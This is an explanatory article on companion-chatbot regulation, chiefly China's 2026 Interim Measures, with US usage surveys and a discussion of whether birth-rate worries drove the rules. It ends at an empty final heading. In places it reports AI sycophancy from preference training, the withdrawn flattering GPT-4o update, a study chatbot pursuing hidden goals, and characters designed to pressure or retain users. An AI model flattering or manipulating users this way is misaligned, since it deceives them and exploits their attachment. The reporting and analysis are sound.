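# Should governments decide how companion chatbots handle romantic attachment?

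## What is a companion chatbot, and what can a state tell it to do?

A companion chatbot, or companion AI system, is a conversational program that maintains a personal relationship with a user, as a friend, partner or relative. Well-known American apps built for this purpose include Replika and Character.AI. Two of the leading ones in China are Xingye, from the Shanghai firm MiniMax, and Maoxiang, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Some users instead make a companion out of a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Doubao. Governments have been writing rules for these relationships since 2025. China's regulation took effect on 15 July 2026, and New York's second companion law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

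Companion chatbots are hard to distinguish from assistants, partly because many users never set out to find a partner. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their chatbot in their own words. Some of this is storytelling, since role play is common on Character.AI and users can write a love scene without being in a relationship with the chatbot.

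General-purpose assistants also blur the line, because some people use them as romantic partners. In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT was the most common platform among young Americans who chat with an AI romantic partner. The people interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) had tried ChatGPT as well as Xingye, Maoxiang and Character.AI for their AI relationships. The questionnaire for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) lists "productivity support" as a possible original reason for seeking an AI companion. This is an answer option, not a result, but the researchers evidently thought some romances might begin with work tasks. A law that defines companion chatbots by what their makers intended will miss these cases, while a definition based on how people use them may cover nearly every capable chatbot.

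### How a language model comes to act as a lover

A language model takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation. Before the user's first message, the companion app inserts hidden instructions that describe a character for the model to play, with a name, a history and a manner of speaking. If the character is a reserved surgeon who is secretly devoted to the user, the most likely reply to "I missed you today" is whatever such a surgeon would say. On Character.AI, users can write these instructions themselves and share the resulting characters, so a stranger or the user, rather than the company, may have written the romantic partner.

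The model retains nothing from one session to the next. The app gives a companion chatbot "memory" by saving past messages, or notes drawn from them, and inserting the relevant ones into the model's input before each new reply. This lets a character ask on Wednesday about Tuesday's job interview, but it often works badly. According to Huxiu's *The "AI Sims" earning $3 million a month* (2026), characters in the life-simulation app Enjoy-AI Town muddle their memories, repeat themselves and drift out of character.

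Training then pushes the replies towards what people like to hear. Developers commonly show human raters pairs of replies and record which one they prefer. They use those choices to train a second model that scores replies. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring reply. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, and some also use ratings from ordinary users. Because people tend to reward praise and agreement, this method can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too flattering, and later said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Sycophancy is harder to spot in a romance, because users can mistake constant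 agreement for devotion.

Designers can also have the character take the initiative. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it over a month, for a total of about 75 hours. Day opened conversations with questions about the user's life and pursued goals that participants did not at first know about. When it kept asking about feelings ("I want to know more about how that made you feel"), participants were more inclined to see intentions behind the words, and some felt pushed. At the end, the researchers showed participants the hidden instructions and the profiles Day had kept of them. Some found this empowering, while for others it spoiled the illusion. Because the study was small and used a purpose-built bot, it is evidence of what the technique can do but not of how common it is in commercial apps.

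Many platforms add a synthetic voice, so that users can "call" their companion, and send pictures of the partner on request. Enjoy-AI Town sells one currency that buys food and gifts tied to a character's level of intimacy, another that unlocks story chapters and key interactions, and a subscription that speeds up the relationship's progress. The app took in about $3 million in the thirty days to 28 November 2026, about 86% of it from the United States. MiniMax relies more on advertising. Its app Xingye and the overseas counterpart, Talkie, brought in $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, about 60% from advertising, 35% from subscriptions and 5% from in-app purchases. Advertisers pay when a user views or clicks on an ad, so longer conversations are worth more. A company would therefore profit from tuning its characters to hold on to lonely people, though none of this proves that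 any company does so.

### How many people use them

Estimates for the United States run from 1% to 33%, mostly because researchers asked different groups different questions. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 from a standing Pew Research Center panel designed to represent the whole adult population. The basic percentages appear in Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) had YouGov screen 4,268 adults online in May to find 1,000 who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Willoughby and colleagues recruited 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married from commercial survey panels. Gizmodo compared two other surveys with sharply different results.

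| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Ever using a chatbot for companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever using one for emotional support or advice | 10% (about 20% of those under 30) |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online | Social or emotional use of assistants such as ChatGPT | 27% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | Partnered US adults, 18 to 30 | "Often" chatting with an AI romantic companion | 15% |
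| Gallup, in Willoughby and colleagues | Young adults, 18 to 28 | An AI "girlfriend or boyfriend" in the past month | 10% |
| Family Studies and YouGov, in Gizmodo | US adults under 40 | Having an AI companion | 1% |
| Match and Kinsey, in Gizmodo | Generation Z | Romantic interactions with AI | 33% |

Pew's 4% is the safest figure for adults in general, though it may be low, because many Character.AI users have something like a companion without calling it that. The 27% covers far more than romance. Only 9% of that group had ever used AI for sexual chat or role play, or roughly 2% of adults online.

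The 15% figure needs more caution. The Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, which published it, exist in part to promote marriage. The respondents came from quota panels, and "often" had no fixed meaning. The report also gives the share of regular users who find it easier to talk about feelings with an AI than with people as 68% in the summary and 88% in the body. A cautious legislator might not base a law on the 15% figure, but it suggests that some people with a human partner also have an artificial one.

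Differences between men and women in the use of chatbots for companionship are modest. Gottfried and colleagues found no gap, and only slightly more women than men sought emotional support. In *Secret Soulmates*, men's use was about five percentage points higher than women's, and married respondents were more likely to chat with an AI partner than those who were dating (17.3% against 13.3%). McClain, Anderson and colleagues found in autumn 2025 that a majority of teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. Their main uses were looking things up (57%) and schoolwork (54%). A rule confined to dedicated companion apps would therefore not cover many of the chatbots that minors already use.

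The best-known number for China is MiniMax's 147 million users for Xingye and Talkie together. MiniMax counted every device that had activated the apps by 30 September 2025, so the total includes people who stopped using them in 2023 and counts a person with two phones twice. An average of 20.1 million devices were active each month in the first nine months of 2025, and 1.39 million users paid for something in that period. All these figures include people outside China.

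However, The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It’s a problem for Beijing*, a New York Times report from March 2026, cites Sensor Tower, a data firm, as finding that downloads of Xingye and Maoxiang had dropped about 95% from their peak the year before. This is compatible with MiniMax's figure, which is a running total and cannot go down. Monthly downloads count new users, so they can collapse even as older users stay.

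The fall also came before the July regulation, so the regulation itself cannot have caused it, although a draft had been public since December. Hong Shen, who studies AI users at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that some people had found they could get a more personal partner from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other general tools. Growth in the wider market is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, and nobody has counted how many users of Chinese AI apps have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) put the apps' monthly users at 499 million in May, up 85.4% in a year. In September, Kim (2026), in the *Tech China* column of the Korean daily ETNews, reported a figure of 577 million from another data firm, with companion services among the growing areas.

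Dedicated apps have had a bad year in both countries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pulled companion apps after the July rule (Stanciuc, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, 2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It has about 12 million users, according to a Reuters figure cited in DoNews' *A top star falls* (2026). The company says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service is still running but will close if no suitable buyer comes forward.

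### Attachment and dependence

Romantic attachment is a user's bond with a chatbot they regard as a lover or partner, whether or not it does any harm. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort that the user finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other parts of life. Either can exist without the other. A married man may be romantically attached to a character he talks to only on Sundays, and a student may be unable to get through an evening without a chatbot she does not love.

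Surveys mostly measure attachment, not dependence. In the Elon poll, 38% of the companion users agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, but only 24% would miss talking to it about personal matters "a lot", and 36% would not miss it at all. After the Chinese withdrawals, Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026), an Associated Press story, described many complaints from grieving users. Such grief is good evidence of attachment, but it does not establish dependence any more than mourning a friend does. To detect dependence, a researcher would have to ask whether people had tried and failed to cut down, and what they had given up to use the chatbot.

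The difference between affection and dependence matters legally because, under China's regulation, services may not "induce emotional dependence or addiction" (quoted in CNA's *'Like my lover'*, 2026). A provider that cannot tell the two apart may suppress both.

### What a state can require

The tools available to a government differ in how far they reach into the relationship. From lightest to heaviest, with an example of each:

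- Disclosure: New York's first companion law makes operators tell users that they are not talking to a human.
- Break reminders: California makes operators remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.
- Crisis protocols: China's December 2025 draft told platforms to intervene when a user showed signs of self-harm.
- Age bars: the GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors.
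- Bans on particular outputs: California requires reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from showing known minors sexually explicit images.
- Bans on a design purpose: Chinese regulators have warned companies not to have "design goals to replace social interaction".
- Review before release: China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion.

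A disclosure notice doesn't change the persona, the memory or the training, so the surgeon character still acts devoted. A crisis protocol needs software that scans messages for signs of danger and interrupts the character when it finds them. An age bar doesn't change adults' conversations, but it depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor, so adults may have to prove their age.

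An output ban directly restricts the words and pictures a chatbot produces, but an inspector can verify compliance by checking a transcript. A ban on a design purpose is vaguer and covers more. Evidence of a forbidden purpose could come from the persona, the unprompted questions, the gift shop or the way the company trained the model, and no single sentence would settle the matter. A nervous provider therefore has reason to remove more than the law requires, which is known as over-compliance. Review before release goes further still, because officials can stop a product before anyone has used it.

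### Four grounds for acting

A state may act to protect children. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families have sued Character.AI, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. The argument for protecting children rests on their immaturity, so it gives no direct reason to restrict adults.

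A state may act to protect consumers from manipulation. The wrong is the seller's conduct, such as having a character plead for a gift or sulk when a subscription lapses, regardless of the buyer's age.

A state may also want to limit adults' choices for their own good, which is called paternalism. This motive can apply even when the company has been honest.

The remaining ground is family or population policy, which concerns the marriages and births a society wants rather than the user. Its strongest form is pronatalism, state policy to raise the number of births. According to Stanciuc, some Chinese users suspect that pronatalism motivated the July rule.

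One rule can serve several of these aims, so an example helps to tell them apart. Suppose a thirty-year-old woman spends her evenings with a chatbot as her romantic partner. She knows it is software, and its provider has never misled or pressured her. Neither child protection nor consumer protection gives the government a reason to interfere. Paternalism gives it a reason only if the relationship is bad for her, but a government that wants more births has a reason even if she is happy.

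## What does China's regulation of companion AI require?

China's regulation does not forbid companies from offering adults a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend. But providers must tell users that they are talking to software, remind them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, keep an emergency contact for them, and end the conversation when they ask to leave.

China's regulation of companion AI is called the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures on 10 April 2026 together with the agencies for economic planning, industry, policing and market supervision. *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, translates all 32 articles. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces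 Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties in English. Companies must also keep following China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

### Which services it covers

Article 2 defines an anthropomorphic interaction service as one that imitates a natural person's character, way of thinking and manner of communicating, and gives the public in mainland China continuing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. The interaction can be through text, pictures, voice or video. This definition covers MiniMax's Xingye but not Talkie, its version for users abroad. The Measures do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to services run from outside China.

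Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, lists work assistants and educational tools among the exempt technologies, but only if the service involves no continuing emotional interaction. ByteDance therefore cannot exempt its chatbot Doubao just by calling it an assistant. Because the maker's intention does not determine whether the rules apply, they partly address the problem of general-purpose chatbots that users turn into partners.

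Whether the rules cover a service depends mostly on whether the interaction is "continuing". Han Kun Law Offices (2026), in *The Regulatory Thread and Compliance Boundaries of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction*, says the rules cover long-term companionship but not a one-off exchange with a customer-service bot. Most cases in between are harder to classify because the Measures set no minimum number of days or messages and do not explain what makes an interaction emotional. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, says in National Business Daily's *New Rules on Anthropomorphic AI Take Effect* (2026) that people understand "emotion" differently, so a company cannot be sure how much of it brings a product under the rules. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, also criticise the definitions. They want separate duties for direct and indirect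 providers, and they object that the Measures identify vulnerable people only by age and not also by mental state.

### What a provider may not do to an adult

Article 8(5) comes closest to regulating love between an adult and a chatbot. In Latham & Watkins' translation, it prohibits "excessively catering to users" and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, to the detriment of users' real relationships. Excessive catering is close to sycophancy, which a chatbot can develop without its company planning to manipulate people.

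*New Rules for Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Guo, 2026) gives the Chinese wording of Article 8(5), which ends with the damage to real relationships. The most natural reading is that the conduct must cause this damage to breach the article. On that reading, a companion that left a user's marriage and friendships intact would not be in breach, however attached the user became. But the Measures don't include a method for proving such damage, and a strict official might treat the user's dependence as enough for a breach.

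Article 8 also prohibits providers from generating pornographic content for adults or minors, so a virtual girlfriend can lawfully be affectionate but not sexually explicit. It also bars them from using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. A character who threatened to leave unless the user bought a gift would likely break this rule.

Under Article 10, providers may not make it their goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They must also be able to warn of over-dependence and guide users on emotional boundaries. If a user stops seeing friends, that alone does not prove the provider had a prohibited goal. Proving it would require other evidence, perhaps internal targets or the way the provider designed its characters.

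Lawyers disagree about what the Measures target. Han Kun's lawyers argue that they target only the use of simulated emotion to manipulate people, not emotional expression or a humanlike persona as such. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes the target as emotional dependency itself, apart from anything a chatbot might say. Han Kun's reading fits Article 8 better, because the article's verbs (catering, inducing, manipulating) all describe the provider's conduct. However, Article 18 requires a warning whenever a provider finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent, even if the provider did nothing to cause it. That duty is paternalistic, but only mildly, because the warning is just a pop-up.

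### Reminders, exits and emergencies

Article 18 requires two different reminders. If a provider finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must tell the user conspicuously, for example in a pop-up, that an AI is generating the conversation. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind the user to watch the time, whether or not they show such signs. Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* both incorrectly describe the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users only.

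Article 19 requires providers to let users leave easily, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. The provider must then stop promptly and may not use further conversation to keep them from leaving. A character can presumably say goodbye, but a company that made it plead with a departing user to stay would break this rule.

The crisis rules intrude more on users' privacy. Article 12 requires providers to collect each user's age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotion, Article 13 requires the chatbot to produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene to help and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact. A sister or colleague may therefore learn of a conversation that an adult user thought was private.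 Article 13 requires companies to protect privacy while doing this but does not specify how.

Article 24 provides for restricting functions or suspending service only when the provider discovers a major safety risk. A user's dependence alone does not oblige a company to cut them off.

### Assessments and fines

A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a companion service or adds a companion feature, and again when new technology substantially changes the service. Article 22 also requires one when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when it might endanger national security or the public interest. The provider must send the report to the provincial branch of the CAC, and the report must cover, among other things, how long people use the service, how old they are and how the company handles users in crisis. Article 25 requires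 app stores to check that this paperwork exists. If an app breaks the rules, the store must promptly refuse to list it, post a warning, or suspend or remove it.

The fines are small. If other laws already provide a penalty, those laws apply under Article 30. Otherwise officials start with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the fault, and may make the provider suspend new registrations. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If someone's life or health has suffered, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Xingye and Talkie together took in roughly $69,000 a day in the first nine months of 2025, so the largest fine is less than half a day's revenue. A large company has much more to lose from suspension or removal from app stores than from a fine.

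### How the draft changed

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January (CAC, 2025). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes an English translation. The final text is easier on companies in several places but much stricter about minors.

| Matter | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
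|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with a list of excluded tools |
| Excessive catering | Not mentioned | Prohibited under Article 8(5) |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | A human operator takes over the chat | The provider intervenes and notifies a contact |
| Emergency contacts | Required for minors and elderly users | Required for all users |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
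| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Two hours of continuous use | Prompt to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The narrower definition removed the industry's biggest uncertainty. Singer and Sheehan (2026) had pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft could cover almost any public chatbot, since most communicate in a humanlike way and will respond to emotion when invited.

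Singer and Sheehan also doubted that the consent rule would survive. Chinese companies generally train on users' conversations by default and let people opt out. The draft would have required them to get each user's separate consent first, which Geopolitechs expected to make the data almost impossible to obtain. The final rule protects only the sensitive part of a conversation. But companion chats probably contain a lot of sensitive material, and Han Kun's lawyers still expect companies to have to change their opt-out practice.

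Human takeover would have required staff who could enter a conversation at any hour. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law whom Singer and Sheehan cite, warned that a stranger suddenly entering a chat that a suicidal person believed was private could make matters worse. The final text drops the takeover requirement but keeps the requirement to call a contact, so part of Daum's concern still applies.

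The most striking change concerns older people. The draft would have barred companies from letting a seventy-year-old widow talk to an imitation of her husband. The Measures require only that companies give older users guidance, clear risk warnings and prompt answers to their requests for help. Article 6 also encourages companies to develop companionship for the elderly.

For minors, however, the final rules are stricter than the draft. The draft would have allowed a sixteen-year-old to have a virtual girlfriend with a parent's permission. Article 14 now prohibits this for everyone under 18, even with a parent's permission, but does not apply to adults. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other anthropomorphic service. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which guardians can receive safety alerts, see a summary of use,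 block particular characters and limit spending.

### The ban that isn't there

Many reports have nevertheless described a general ban. Curl (2026) makes this error in the headline *China Bans AI Companion Bots, Millions Bid Farewell to Virtual Partners*. Fortune's headline describes Beijing as deleting people's AI boyfriends, although companies deleted them. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) refers to a ban on AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", but omits the provider's conduct and the damage to real relationships.

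The Chinese commentary *Don't Use Soft Porn as a Springboard for Agents* (Huxiu, 2026) wrongly describes the new rules as prohibiting simulated intimacy in content and hardware. The 32 articles ban pornography and bar virtual intimate relationships for minors, but they don't bar such relationships for adults. Some users suspect that concerns about marriage and births motivated the rules, but the articles don't mention either.

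Official policy is fairly friendly to the industry. A 2025 State Council plan calls for faster development of companion AI, as Geopolitechs notes, and Article 3 promises "inclusive and prudent" supervision. *Farewell to "Cyber Lovers"?* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the CAC, in its published explanation, said it wanted to address harm to minors, information security, threats to life and health, and ethical problems. The CAC also praised the technology's potential in caring for children and the elderly.

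### How a standard could define "emotional interaction"

Chinese regulators often write a broad rule first and leave the details to a technical standard. The 2023 regulation on generative AI told companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but gave them no way to test for compliance. Some months later TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, explained how to check training data and a model's answers for forbidden content. The later rule on labelling AI-generated material and its technical standard took effect on the same day, 1 September 2025.

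TC260 asked for submissions on a companion standard while the Measures were still a draft. One of its members, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, proposed a test for emotional interaction, which Singer and Sheehan describe. Hong would ask whether:

- the system has an emotion-recognition capability that is switched on;
- what it recognises changes its replies;
- it has a "structured empathetic style".

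A dialogue that meets any two of these conditions would count as emotional interaction. Suppose a user tells a work assistant, "I can't face another day of this," and the assistant detects distress and softens its reply. That exchange would meet the first two conditions, even if the assistant's style was otherwise dry. A companion that used the same endearments whatever the user's mood would meet only the third, so its dialogue would not count. Hong's approach therefore regulates a product based on what it does in conversation, regardless of what its maker calls it.

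The test is technically difficult to apply. Some products have a separate component that labels a user's mood, and an inspector can see whether it is on. A language model can detect sadness in a user's words and adjust its answer without one, so nearly every capable chatbot might meet the first two conditions. The final text requires continuing interaction, which would exclude some of these cases, but Hong's three conditions do not measure continuity. A standard would have to add a criterion for it, perhaps memory between sessions or a stable persona.

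The Measures took effect before the supporting standards were ready. On 15 July, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Guo that drawing them up was among the next steps. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, sees the lack of thresholds as the main practical problem. In an interview for *The Changing Business of Anthropomorphic Interaction Services* (Feng, 2026), Zhang said companies have no quantitative standard for judging when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a user's emotions call for human intervention.

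### What the big companies switched off

Three of China's largest technology companies removed "agents" from their general-purpose assistants around the time the Measures took effect. Agents were characters that users could create or choose. On Doubao, a user could give an agent a name, a role and a voice. Many people used agents as partners, and others used them as confidants or imitations of someone who had died.

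Tencent went first, removing the agents from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance announced on 3 July that it would close Doubao's agents on 15 July, and Alibaba set the same date for its assistant Qianwen. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's *Doubao, Qianwen and Yuanbao Remove Their Agents* (2026), Doubao users could still view and save their conversations until 15 October, and ByteDance told them they could create new characters on its dedicated companion app, Maoxiang. Qianwen users immediately lost access to their characters and chat histories, and Alibaba offered them no replacement.

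The three companies removed features from their assistants, and ByteDance kept its companion app, Maoxiang. The Measures apply much more clearly to Maoxiang than to ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, so if they had banned romance for adults, ByteDance should have removed Maoxiang first. Caixin Global's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) describes the regulations as "prompting" the companies to disable the features, which is more accurate than Stanciuc's statement that the rule forced them to pull companion apps.

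ByteDance's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason, but outsiders have offered fuller explanations. Zhang believes the platforms feared that agents built for other purposes would also serve as companions. The rules don't cover an agent built to do research or write documents, but such an agent may gradually become a companion if it remembers a user's feelings. In Zhang's view, the companies had so many characters to inspect that they found it safer to end access to them. In Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropomorphic AI Services Must Not Cross the Red Lines* (2026), the computer scientist Sang Jitao also connects the closures with long-term memory and character settings, which let an emotional relationship continue.

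Someone who works on content safety for AI products told Southern Metropolis Daily that the large companies had also not finished the new safety assessments and took the agents down in the meantime. If that is right, some of the agents could return. Tian Feng, a technology commentator whom Feng interviewed, stresses liability instead. Doubao and Qianwen easily exceed the user thresholds, and each new character adds to what their operators must police. Shanghai's internet regulator had already removed 14,000 offending agents in a separate campaign.

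I find the commercial explanation the most convincing for ByteDance in particular.

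## Is China's regulation meant to raise the birth rate?

Raising the birth rate was probably not the main purpose of the Measures, though worry about marriage may well have been one of officials' reasons for them. Many people think the birth rate mattered more. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that any app gets banned if it leaves women too absorbed to have children. An article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, says Beijing wants people to "stop dating machines and start having babies".

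Such statements can mean three different things:

- Births were the purpose, so officials would not have written the rules without that worry.
- Births were one motive among several.
- The rules serve pronatalism whatever officials had in mind, because they discourage a substitute for marriage.

Only the first would make the regulation a piece of population policy.

### Fewer weddings, fewer births

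China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, 17% fewer than in 2024 and the fewest since records began in 1949. The political scientist Patricia Thornton, in *Why Xi's Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing*, contrasts this with 18.5 million in 2016, the first full year in which every couple could have two children. The population has shrunk for four years in a row, to 1.405 billion, according to The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026).

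Marriage has declined too. The Guardian's *'Now it's about personal happiness'* (2025) cites the sociologist Wang Feng's finding that more than 40% of urban Chinese aged 25 to 29 have never married, up from 9% in 2000. Few Chinese women have children outside marriage, so a government that wants a higher birth rate also wants more people to marry.

The Chinese state is spending heavily to reverse the fall in births. Thornton cites an estimate of 180 billion yuan (about $26 billion) for its birth-support policies in 2026, but expects the money to achieve little. Raising a child to age 17 costs about 538,000 yuan on average, and Thornton argues that the state is much better at forbidding things than at providing them. That could be a reason to suspect that the chatbot regulation is meant to raise the birth rate, since a rule against chatbots costs the treasury almost nothing.

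Chatbots did not start the decline, however. Births had already dropped to 15.23 million by 2018. In January 2023, when today's companion apps barely existed, China reported its first fall in population since 1961. If officials had births in mind when they wrote the Measures, they were worrying about what chatbots might do in future.

### Why people suspect a birth motive

The CAC, which led the work on the Measures, also polices what people post about marriage. On 12 February 2026, two months before issuing the Measures, it announced a month-long clean-up of social media for the Lunar New Year. According to *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content during Lunar New Year*, an AFP report in The Star, the CAC told platforms to remove posts that exaggerated "fear of marriage" and "anxiety about childbirth". It also singled out mass-produced AI content that plays up family quarrels,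 such as between wives and their mothers-in-law.

In late February, Weibo announced that it had suspended the comedian Xiao Pa (Paziliyaer Paerhati), citing the campaign and accusing her of inciting gender antagonism and creating anxiety about marriage and childbirth. She had posted that she had spent two days in bed with a high fever, and joked that if she had a husband and children, she would be dragging herself up to cook for them. Thornton quotes one reaction from X: "The emperor is anxious, and the eunuchs even more so." As that joke suggests, the suspension may reflect a nervous company's guess at what the regulator wanted, since the announcement came from Weibo.

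The CAC's own notice is better evidence. The agency evidently wants talk that puts people off marriage removed from the internet, and officials who think that way could easily dislike virtual boyfriends too. But the notice also suggests that the CAC names marriage and childbirth when it wants to act on them, and the Measures mention neither.

The Chinese rules come closest to addressing marriage in Article 8(5), which covers damage to users' "real-world interpersonal relationships", in the translation given in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). These relationships include friendships and family ties as well as marriages. *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (Xin, 2026) compares the December draft, which already barred services that harm social relationships, with the laws of New York and California.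 Xin, a researcher at Fudan University, concludes that the American laws treat the user as an individual who chooses rationally, while the Chinese rules treat the user as part of a web of relationships that the state should keep healthy. If Xin is right, the wording reflects a general view of society that covers marriage along with other relationships.

On this question, journalists most often cite Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He told The Wall Street Journal in July that officials dislike the idea of many people having deep relationships with chatbots that could "take them out of the marriage market", according to Fox Business' *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens*. He also asked whether, in three or four years, 15 million Chinese women might say they were not having children because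 their partner was a chatbot, though he meant the number as a hypothetical.

Sheehan follows Chinese regulators closely, so the remark deserves some weight. But it is an outsider's description of what officials think, and Sheehan said they also feared addiction, dependency and other social problems. When Singer and Sheehan explained at length in February why China was worried about AI companions, they did not mention births. The remark therefore suggests that raising the birth rate is one motive among several. Carnegie Mellon researcher Hong Shen was more tentative, saying in a New York Times report carried by The Star that the government's obsession with low birthrates "may" be contributing to a wider rethink of AI.

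### What a rule for raising births would look like

Some of the choices in the Measures would be odd if officials had designed them to produce marriages. The only outright ban on virtual partners covers people under 18, who are too young to marry in China (the minimum age is 20 for women and 22 for men). A single woman of 28 may keep her virtual boyfriend, although she is the kind of person a pronatalist would most like to see married. Officials might hope that teenagers who never fall for a chatbot will look for human partners later, but a ban limited to minors would be an unlikely first step for a government that wanted more births soon.

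Many 28-year-old women lost their chatbot partners when the big companies removed their characters in July, so they understandably thought the rule was aimed at them.

The rules' treatment of older people also fits the theory badly. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and their friendships don't directly affect births. Yet Article 6 encourages companies to offer them companionship, and officials dropped the draft's ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, begins with a 78-year-old retired teacher who chats to her smart speaker. It then cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% of whom said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. A psychologist in the article names children and older adults, neither of whom are about to have babies, as the groups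 most prone to attachment.

The legal basis of the Measures doesn't concern population either. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 1 cites laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and the protection of minors online, but not China's Population and Family Planning Law. The five agencies that issued the Measures don't include the National Health Commission, which runs the childcare subsidies, or the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers marriages. Their absence is only modest evidence, because the economic planning agency, whose work extends to population, did sign.

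Article 1 gives national security as an aim, but this is weak evidence that the regulation is meant to raise the birth rate, even though a government white paper made support for childbirth part of the country's security strategy in May 2025. Chinese internet rules routinely cite national security, and the content that Article 8 prohibits on that ground concerns things like separatism and the overthrow of state power.

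Officials have not mentioned births when explaining the rules. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a CAC official lists the aims as healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), written for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, lists the same aims. The CAC's longer explanation, as Cheng reported it, gave no demographic aim either. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, came slightly closer to the subject in April with a report on harm to mental health and real-life relationships, according to Fortune.

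The officials' silence is evidence against the theory, because the government discusses births openly elsewhere. The premier promised childcare subsidies in the government's 2025 work report, and the CAC named childbirth in its February notice. The silence doesn't refute the theory, since officials may have foreseen that linking chatbots to births would invite the kind of mockery that followed Xiao Pa's suspension.

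The State Council, China's cabinet, also asked for more companion apps in its August 2025 opinion on "AI+", a programme for spreading AI through the economy and daily life. Dong and Wang trace the idea to a 2017 plan in which the government asked for assistants capable of emotional interaction. The cabinet is unlikely to have encouraged such apps if it saw them mainly as a threat to births. But a "companion" can also be a talking toy or a helper for a widower, so the opinion does not prove that the government is unconcerned about virtual boyfriends.

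### Reasons that have nothing to do with births

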